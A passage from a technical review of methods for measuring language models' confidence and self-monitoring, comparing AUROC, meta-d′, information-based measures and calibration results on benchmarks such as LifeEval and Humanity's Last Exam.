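A tester can fix this by comparing only answers from the same level. Pooling all the same-level pairs gives a single figure, 54.5/70 = 0.78 for Model C. A tester who prefers a correlation can subtract each level's average from the confidence values and the results before calculating it, which lowers Model C's correlation from 0.65 to 0.53. This correlation can't be calculated for Models A and B because their confidence doesn't vary within a level.

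Results for single levels need more data than pooled results. Model C's 0.94 at level 1 was calculated with only one wrong answer. In the design with 200 problems per level, a model whose confidence is random within levels would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 at the easiest and hardest levels and 0.04 at the middle one. Pooling all same-level pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.02. The pooled figure is therefore the better main result, and the single-level results are useful for identifying a model that monitors itself well only on easy problems.

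Grouping problems by level controls for difficulty only roughly, since two puzzles with six brackets can still differ in difficulty. The tester can group them more finely, for instance by how often other models solve them, because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The strictest control is to compare the model's right and wrong attempts at the same problem. This holds every feature of the question constant, but it excludes problems that the model always solves or always fails.

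Controlling for difficulty can also hide some real self-monitoring. A model might lower its confidence at level 4 because it detected trouble in its own attempts, and the within-level figure would not reflect that. A model with a within-level AUROC of 0.5 may therefore still have some self-monitoring. Comparing levels can't show whether it does, because a model that simply counted brackets would do just as well.

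### Meta-d′ and its ratio

Even at a single level of difficulty, AUROC depends on how well the model does the task. Psychologists developed a measure called meta-d′ to correct for this. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, so the # puzzles would need a different form, such as "3 # (4 # 2) = 14. True or false?"

The method starts from d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of performance on the task:

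d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that it calls true. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%, their *z* values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

Signal detection theory, the source of this formula, assumes that each statement produces some amount of internal evidence. The amounts for true and false statements follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The model answers "true" when the evidence is above a cut-off. An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence and be most confident when that evidence was furthest from the cut-off.

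Under these assumptions, with the cut-off midway between the curves, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80. It monitors itself perfectly in both cases, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from its performance on the task.

Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Suppose the model with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer with a d′ of about 1 would produce similar ratings, so meta-d′ is about 1 and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is about 0.5. In practice, a program finds the meta-d′ that best fits the whole distribution of ratings on right and wrong answers. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence.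 The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gathers more evidence after answering, for example by checking its work.

The correction assumes that the bell curves have equal widths, which may not be true, and the ratio becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero. Fleming and Lau also assume roughly constant difficulty, so the ratio doesn't correct for mixed difficulty levels. In Rahnev and Fleming's data, mixing contrasts raised the ratio by 0.178. In a published correction to their paper, they attribute part of that rise, but not the rise in AUROC or phi, to noise in the confidence ratings.

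In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found that none had every desirable property. Many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave poorly reproducible scores when the same people were tested in another session. He also measured precision by altering the confidence ratings in 2% of trials, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones. The average measure fell by 0.35 times its normal random variation with 50 trials and 1.04 times with 400. Even with 400 trials, a small difference between two models could easily go unnoticed.

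### Signal-detection studies of language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the ratio to tasks that suit it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

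| Model | Task | d′ | meta-d′/d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Deleted "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | Deleted "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
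| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | Deleted "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's AUROC differs by 0.14 between the first two tasks, while its ratio hardly changes. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral on the second. Across the nine rows, AUROC and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9, and Servajean and Servajean conclude that task performance contaminates AUROC.

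Performance is probably not the only cause, because the models used the full range of ratings only on the first task, and AUROC is lower when a model uses few ratings. On the task with the deleted "the", Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 would give an ideal observer with a fine-grained scale an AUROC of about 0.64, but Mistral's AUROC was 0.55. Real sentences vary in difficulty, so some of the ratios may be too high for the reason that Rahnev and Fleming describe.

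The same study used signal detection to test whether the models adjust their answers to risk, which is control rather than monitoring. In all three tasks, when the prompt said that one of the two answers carried a high risk, GPT-5 required more evidence before giving that answer. The other models usually did the same. The study does not claim that any of these results show genuine self-monitoring.

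The ratio is much harder to justify when the model writes its own answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes meta-d′ as strictly limited to tasks with two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that open questions offer no choice between two fixed answers from which to calculate d′. If the tester uses right and wrong answers in place of true and false statements, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli had used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew it.

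The numerator and denominator of Dai and Wang's efficiency ratio both come from the confidence ratings, which causes a related problem that their AUROC values avoid. When confidence is rated from 0 to 100, AUROC ranges from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, and it ranks the six main models in the same order as the ratio.

### Measuring confidence as information

Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory that works for any kind of question. It measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right:

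information share = (*H*(*ȳ*) − Σ (*n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*) *H*(*q*<sub>k</sub>)) / *H*(*ȳ*)

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

As in the Brier decomposition, *q*<sub>k</sub> is the accuracy in group *k*. *H* is 1 when right and wrong are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. In the example of 40 problems, *H*(0.55) is 0.993. Knowing Model B's confidence reduces the average uncertainty to 0.761, which removes a 0.23 share of the original uncertainty. Model A has the same share because it forms the same groups, and Model C has 0.33. Chance inflates these values, since four ratings assigned at random to 40 problems would score about 0.05 on average. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values many times and subtracting the average score of the shuffled data.

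He tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, which makes 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. At a temperature of 1, the trivia results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Information share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
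| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The most accurate model has the least informative confidence. If a user keeps only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rises by 26.3 percentage points for the Llama base model and by 17.4 for Gemma. The information share puts the four models in the same order as this gain does, but so does AUROC, and four models are too few to tell which measure predicts the gain better.

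Marking errors caused much of the pattern reported in an earlier version of the paper, where information fell steadily as accuracy rose. The program that marked the answers often rejected a correct name inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected this, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its information share fell from first place to third. On the search-engine questions, the rank correlation between accuracy and information is now zero. People judged that 18.4% of the answers rejected by the revised program were still correct. Puzzles with a single checkable value avoid most of these marking errors.

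Two other results held after the correction. Confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models, so an average over subjects can hide a subject where confidence is less informative. Temperature affected accuracy and monitoring differently. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, accuracy fell as temperature rose, while the information share changed by less than 0.03 for three of the models.

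*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier study of 168,000 answers from three of the same models, found that AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between temperatures of 0.1 and 2. Over the same range, the Llama base model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. High temperatures make the model write improbable words, and these mistakes probably stand out because their token probabilities are low. The model hadn't learned anything about its own knowledge. The study's marking program missed about 30% of right answers, so its exact values are doubtful.

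The earlier study also estimated the widths of the two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong. In every condition, confidence varied more on right answers than on wrong ones. The later study, which used corrected marks and different bins, found the same for two models, the reverse for the Llama base model and almost equal widths for Gemma. Equal widths therefore can't be assumed, but which curve is wider depends on the analysis as well as the model.

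None of these results separates self-monitoring from recognising difficulty. Model B has an information share of 0.23 even though it doesn't distinguish between problems at the same difficulty level, so a model could reach Cacioli's values partly by recognising which trivia questions are obscure.

### The AAAI 2025 separation method

In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (AAAI 2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues adapted the ratio to multiple-choice questions. They split each question into two-choice questions by pairing the correct option with each wrong one, and asked each one in both orders. They then calculated the d′ that would explain the model's confidence if its monitoring were ideal, and divided it by the model's actual d′.

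One study tested Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight sets of questions, from logic to medicine. Averaged over three ways of obtaining confidence, their scores were 0.32, 0.48 and 0.55 respectively. The method of obtaining confidence mattered more than the model. GPT-3.5 scored 0.32 when it stated its confidence as a number and 0.60 when the researchers measured its confidence by agreement among repeated answers.

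Their main evidence that the method separates monitoring from ability is that its scores barely change between question sets. GPT-3.5's stated confidence scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight sets. The scores' coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.009 for their method and 0.73 for AUROC.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a useless measure that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable. Servajean and Servajean found ratios from 0.69 to 0.90 for a single model on three tasks, which makes near-identical scores on eight very different subjects surprising. The AUROC figure is also odd. Eight values between 0.5 and 1 can't have a coefficient of variation above about 0.4, so some must have been far below chance. Adjusting for ability is a sound idea, but this experiment doesn't show that the adjustment worked.

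### Which measure to use

The added complexity is worthwhile only when it solves a problem that the test actually has:

| Measure | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Correlation, single answers | For a quick summary, or to compare *r*² with the skill score |
| Correlation, level averages | To describe a graph of confidence against difficulty |
| AUROC within levels | Whenever difficulty varies |
| meta-d′/d′ | For two-choice tasks of constant difficulty, when models differ in ability and the tester has thousands of answers |
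| Information share | For open questions, when higher confidence doesn't always mean higher accuracy |

For the # puzzles, AUROC over all same-level pairs should be the main measure of discrimination. The tester should report it with a resampled interval, alongside the pooled AUROC and the value a model would get if its confidence depended only on the level. The information share adds little if accuracy rises steadily with confidence, and in Cacioli's data it gave the same ranking of models as AUROC.

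Converting the puzzles to true-or-false statements just to calculate meta-d′ would not be worthwhile. A model could then get half of them right by guessing, so the levels at 30% and 10% accuracy would disappear. The tester would also need to fit the ratio separately at each level, and 200 answers are too few for that. Because accuracy is matched within each level, AUROC already allows a reasonably fair comparison between two models at that level if both solve a similar share of the problems. If one solves 90% of a level and the other 50%, the tester should instead generate a separate set for each model, adjusting the difficulty until their accuracies match.

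## How confidence changes as problems get harder

A model's confidence can fall with each increase in difficulty, but by less than its accuracy does. In the invented example of 40 problems, Model A is overconfident by 5 percentage points at the easiest level and by 50 at the hardest. Researchers have found a similar pattern in people and, more recently, in language models.

### The hard-easy effect

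People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues looked for this hard-easy effect in language models, and trace the human finding to a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They prefer a statistical explanation to one based on people's motives, which some psychologists use to explain biases in confidence. A statistical explanation could also apply to a machine, because it needs no motive.

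On this account, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A harder problem lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the solver notices the difficulty. Suppose confidence moves half as far as accuracy:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Confidence | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Overconfidence | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |

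This solver's average confidence equals its average accuracy, but it is overconfident wherever its accuracy is below 50%. If it added 10 points to every rating, it would be overconfident wherever its accuracy is below 70%.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect. Suppose a model is given equal numbers of easy and hard puzzles, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. It can't tell for certain whether a puzzle is easy or hard, but it has a cue that is right 80% of the time. When the cue indicates an easy puzzle, the model's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When the cue indicates a hard one, the chance is 0.26. If the model reports these chances as its confidence, 74% of its answers at 0.74 will be right and 26% of those at 0.26, so it is perfectly calibrated.

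If a tester sorts the same answers by true difficulty, the model looks miscalibrated. On the easy puzzles, its average confidence is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.64, which is 26 points too low. On the hard puzzles, it is 0.36, which is 26 points too high. The tester should therefore also sort the answers by stated confidence before concluding that the model is miscalibrated. If each confidence level matches its success rate, the hard-easy effect only means that the model has limited information about difficulty.

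Noise of this kind makes confidence change less with difficulty, but it doesn't raise average confidence. If a model's average confidence is above its average accuracy, something else must be raising it. Michael and colleagues suggest that a model can't adjust its confidence for relevant knowledge that it doesn't know it lacks. Like Steyvers and Peters, they also think that training on human ratings may contribute.

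### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues registered their analyses in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On most questions, the model reasoned briefly, answered and gave its confidence as a probability. They report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting every question equally in their detailed results gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point gap.

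The gap varies a great deal between question sets. Averaged over the 11 models, the results were:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
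| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the others, as the hard-easy effect predicts. However, the sets also differed in how the models reported their confidence. On the science, reading and logic questions, each model had to divide its probability among all the options, which may have lowered the probability it gave its chosen answer. On the trivia questions, it gave a single number. Michael and colleagues also made this comparison after the fact, so their preregistration doesn't strengthen it.

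On the same logic puzzles, the models differed much less in confidence than in accuracy. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got at least 95% of the puzzles right, while the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Average confidence was 94% for the first four and 78% for the rest, a difference of 16 points, while accuracy differed by 59 points. GPT-4o was slightly more confident than o3 (86% against 82%), although it got 36% of the puzzles right and o3 got 97%. These figures come from only 86 puzzles, because the researchers dropped every question that any model failed to answer in a usable form.

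In HaluEval, each model rated answers that the researchers had supplied but the prompt presented as the model's own. About half were wrong, but Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.45. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an ECE of 0.08, so calibration doesn't always improve from one model to the next.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else constant. In a typical question, the model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25. It has to guess how old he will be when he dies and state how certain it is that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the age already reached or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

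Nobody has to wait for the man to die, because US life tables give the probability that the guess is right. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r* years, it is

probability = Σ *S*<sub>i</sub> × *q*<sub>i</sub>, for every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*,

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the chance of surviving from the current age to age *i*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Suppose the guess is 80 with a margin of one year, the chance of reaching 79 is 0.60, and the chances of dying at 79, 80 and 81 are 0.05, 0.055 and 0.06. The chance of reaching 80 is then 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the chance of reaching 81 is 0.57 × 0.945 = 0.539. The guess has a probability of 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.57 × 0.055 + 0.539 × 0.06 = 0.094 of being right.

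The researchers define a question's difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. If that guess has a 20% chance of being right, the difficulty is 0.80. This measure doesn't depend on which questions a model got wrong. It also removes luck from the scoring, since the tester compares the model's stated confidence with a known probability instead of with a single right or wrong answer.

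With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest level to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence rose by 46, or 56% as much.

Michael and colleagues summarise each model's response with a hard-easy coefficient, the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. It is close to 0 if confidence falls as fast as the best achievable success rate, and close to 1 if confidence doesn't change at all. The last column below shows the share of a model's responses in which its written reasoning clearly used specific values from the life tables:

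| Model | Type | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient | Used life-table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.031 | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.025 | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.029 | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.098 | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.063 | 0.327 | 0.3% |
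| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.085 | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.124 | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.185 | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.142 | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.267 | 0.996 | 0.0% |

The reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, did much better than the chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their average hard-easy coefficient was 0.168, compared with 0.732. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. It would be lower if measured against whether each answer was right, because that depends partly on luck. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty.

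A difference in accuracy can't explain this gap, since the reasoning models scored 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%, where the best possible guesses would score 56.8% on average. Reasoning may not be the whole cause either, since several of the chat models are older or smaller. The division into two types is also rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model but did as well as the best reasoning models on the logic puzzles, and its hard-easy coefficient is close to o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 count as reasoning models but got fewer than half of those puzzles right, so they may have run without extended reasoning.

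The three models with the lowest ECE also used life-table values most often. To check whether this explained their results, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, judge the reasoning in all 8,261 responses. Sonnet 4 found no sign of the tables in 50.7% of them. In those responses, the reasoning models still had a lower average coefficient, 0.197 against 0.728. But the check is weak for the three models that used the tables most, because only 35 to 45 responses remained for each. On its 36 remaining responses, o3's coefficient was 0.412, more than twice its original value. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can respond to difficulty without using life-table values.

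LifeEval tests how confidence responds to difficulty, but it doesn't test novelty. The American mortality tables it uses are public, and the difficulty is visible in the question, since a margin of one year is obviously harder than a margin of 20. A model can calculate the right confidence by recalling the tables and adding up the right entries, without assessing its own state. A good result is therefore weak evidence of self-monitoring, but a bad one is more informative, because a model that barely lowers its confidence when the difficulty is visible seems unlikely to do better when it is hidden.

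### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions at the limits of expert knowledge. In the paper that introduced it, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that the best models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the six models in the launch results got between 3.3% and 9.4% of the questions right, with calibration errors above 80%.

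The calibration error in these results is a relative of ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps:

calibration error = √(Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*)(accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>)²)

The calibration error is the square root of the reliability term, apart from the binning. A model that gets 5% of the questions right and always states a confidence of 90% has a calibration error of 85%.

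How the organisers chose the questions contributed to the high errors. Scale AI, one of the two founding organisations, explains on its results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, that a question with a short answer could go forward only if several leading models got it wrong. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 200 wrong. If the organisers keep only those 200, the model's accuracy on the new set is 0 and its calibration error is 80%, although the model hasn't changed. The real filter was less direct, since the models answered the questions again in the final test, but it still favoured questions on which models were overconfident.

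By 7 August 2025, the most accurate model in Scale AI's results had reached 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50%. The lowest error was 34%, for a model with an accuracy of 20.3%. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* names several of the models in the results of 1 May 2026, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the later figures. The last column is the error each model would have had if it had stated 100% on every question:

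| Model | Date of results | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1 May 2026 | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |
| GLM 4.5 | 1 May 2026 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 May 2026 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Muse Spark | 1 May 2026 | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
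| Second place | 24 November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| First place | 24 November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

Calibration errors have fallen a long way since the launch, but much of the fall would have happened even if models had not changed how they state their confidence, because a model that always claims certainty becomes less overconfident as it gets more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a far lower error than Nova Pro, but its error is closer to that of an always-certain model with the same accuracy. The same is true of the first-place model in November, whose error is 6 points below that of its always-certain equivalent, compared with 16 points for Nova Pro.

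The second-place model has almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 20% instead of 51%. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so this model's average confidence was at most about 67%. Current models can therefore be better calibrated on very hard questions without being more accurate. Scale Labs lists no calibration error for one of the newest entries, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had an accuracy of 46.1%.

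Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the answer key. According to Wikipedia, a FutureHouse investigation in July 2025 suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. As with SWE-bench Verified, a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and looks overconfident. These faults account for a growing share of the recorded errors as models improve. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a revised version of the set with corrections and some harder questions.

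The results also can't show whether the models are more confident when they are right, because Scale Labs publishes no measure of discrimination. Most of the questions have been public since early 2025, so they aren't new to recent models. The organisers keep a private set but don't publish results for it.

### Low confidence on problems a model can solve

An informal test posted on an online forum seems to contradict the hard-easy effect. The writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems, with factors ranging from three to fourteen digits, and asked for its confidence before it solved them without code or a calculator. Its confidence fell from 92% on the three-digit problem to 15% on the six-digit problem, which it solved, and was below 0.5% from eight digits on. With a different prompt, it got all twelve right. The writer reports similar underconfidence in GPT-5.2 and Gemini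 3.

The prompts explain much of the contrast. The model gave the ratings below 0.5% in response to a plain request and then gave up on the longer problems, so those ratings were a reasonable forecast of that attempt. The successful prompt included instructions to make a full effort and check every result by a second method, along with a claim that another copy of the model had solved all twelve. The model seems to have underestimated what it could do with more effort. On the plain prompt, it was most clearly underconfident about the five-digit and six-digit problems, which it rated at 40% and 15% and solved.

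The test suggests that a model's confidence before attempting a problem depends on how much effort it expects to make. When the writer only asked for the chance of solving a nine-digit multiplication, the model put it at 0.1%. When the prompt added that the model would have to solve the problem, the figure was between 15% and 25%. The evidence is thin, because the writer ran each test four times, discarded one run as an outlier and couldn't rule out that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were secretly running code.

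### Do more accurate models monitor themselves better?

If self-monitoring improved with general ability, overconfidence on hard problems might disappear as models got better. The two models with almost equal accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam are one reason to doubt that calibration is closely linked to ability. The broadest comparison of discrimination is the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, in which Cacioli used 10,480 evaluations to measure how much more often each of 20 models withdrew wrong answers than right ones.

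Cacioli's correlations also count against his claim that the rankings for accuracy and monitoring are largely inverted. He reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdrawal gap and calls the two approximately independent. Among the 12 models whose ranks he lists, the rank correlation is about −0.19, while a full inversion would give −1. Much of the pattern in his study of four open models, which he cites as separate support for the inversion, came from marking errors he later corrected.

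Larger models didn't consistently monitor themselves better either. On the 90 questions that Cacioli designed to test calibration, the withdrawal gap changed differently in each family:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemma | 18.3 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

The largest Qwen model is a specialised coding model, so size is not the only difference in that row. With 90 questions and one run per model, a few different answers could also change the order.

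Six questions in the battery are more informative about difficulty. They concern invented words, and Cacioli wrote them to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet that it was correct. The questions were hard but evidently didn't look hard, and a model that judges by appearances will be most overconfident on such questions. Six questions are very few, but the agreement among the models is striking.

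The battery works less well for classifying individual models. Cacioli sorts them into three profiles, including one for models that keep nearly every answer, but moving his cut-offs by five percentage points changes the profile of nine or ten of the 20 models. A model's results also depend on the subject of the questions. GLM-5 showed no withdrawal gap on the calibration questions but a gap of 59.1 points on the social reasoning questions.

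Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, found a similar inconsistency within one model. He gave eight models 78 questions across five tasks, two of which compared stated confidence with correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on one of these two tasks, 88 out of 100, and the worst on the other, 41. On the first, which had 24 questions and a confidence scale from 1 to 10, it was more confident when it was right. On the second, which had 12 factual questions and a scale from 0 to 100, it gave a confidence of 100 on eleven questions and 95 on the other, although the scoring program marked four of its answers wrong.

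The 47-point difference exaggerates the inconsistency. Oliveira subtracts points when a model's confidence varies too little, using thresholds he set after seeing the data. Without these penalties, the second score is 60 and the difference is 28 points. At least one of the four errors was also a marking mistake. Gemini named the right winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the program rejected the answer because it included a middle initial.

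The two confidence scales could account for more of the difference. Oliveira rules out format as an explanation because both tasks used the same format, but the tasks used different scales. Dai and Wang found that changing only the scale affects how well a model's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave most of its answers the maximum rating on the scale from 0 to 100. Oliveira would have to repeat both tasks with the same scale to show that the inconsistency comes from the questions.

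Oliveira calls the Probe exploratory, and none of its five tasks met both of his conditions for reliability. He required 90% agreement among the 69 people who took a shorter version, and at least 0.25 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Four of the tasks scored between 0.00 and 0.13 on the second measure. The results also don't establish whether more accurate models monitor themselves better. Overall Probe scores have a rank correlation of 0.64 with results on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, but with only eight models the 95% interval is wide, from −0.11 to 0.93.

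## Whether calibration carries over to unfamiliar problems

Developers can train a model to give better confidence ratings, and the training usually works on questions like the ones they used. A test on novel problems depends on how far the improvement reaches beyond those questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at the AI company Anthropic to predict from a question alone whether they could answer it. For each question in a set of trivia, they had the model answer 30 times and took the share of right answers as the target. They then tried the trained model on tasks it had not practised. For comparison, they trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming together:

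| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

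AUROC here measures how well the model's confidence separates questions it answers correctly more than half the time from the rest. Discrimination carried over from trivia to arithmetic better than calibration did. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times what it reached with arithmetic practice. On story completion, it gave low confidence to nearly everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 0.5. Broader training improved discrimination on grade-school mathematics, which neither version had practised, but turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one.

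Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned about itself or only about which questions are hard. They trained two models of the same size and design that had learned from different text, then compared their confidence on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average confidence was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but the difference was small, at about six percentage points.

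The model's trained confidence also changed with information in the prompt. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's estimated chance of answering correctly was 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had used only questions without added context. The model had evidently learned more than a list of easy and hard topics. But any reader could see that the article contained the answer, so the increase isn't evidence that the model has special access to its own state.

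### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, used a similar method to find out what a model learns from such training. They tested ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from three sources: about 10,000 on academic subjects, 100,000 on medicine and 120,000 generated arithmetic problems such as 48213 × 87. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, making five sets in all.

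They assigned whole topics to either training or testing, with about 90% of the questions in training, and chose the topics so that accuracy was similar in both parts. A model might therefore train on most branches of medicine and see ophthalmology questions only in the test. In arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number. Training included addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers and multiplication by longer ones, so the test problems were much closer to the training problems than in the medicine example.

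The models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers read the probability of each option directly. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They also measured output consistency, which is how concentrated the probabilities are on a single option:

output consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

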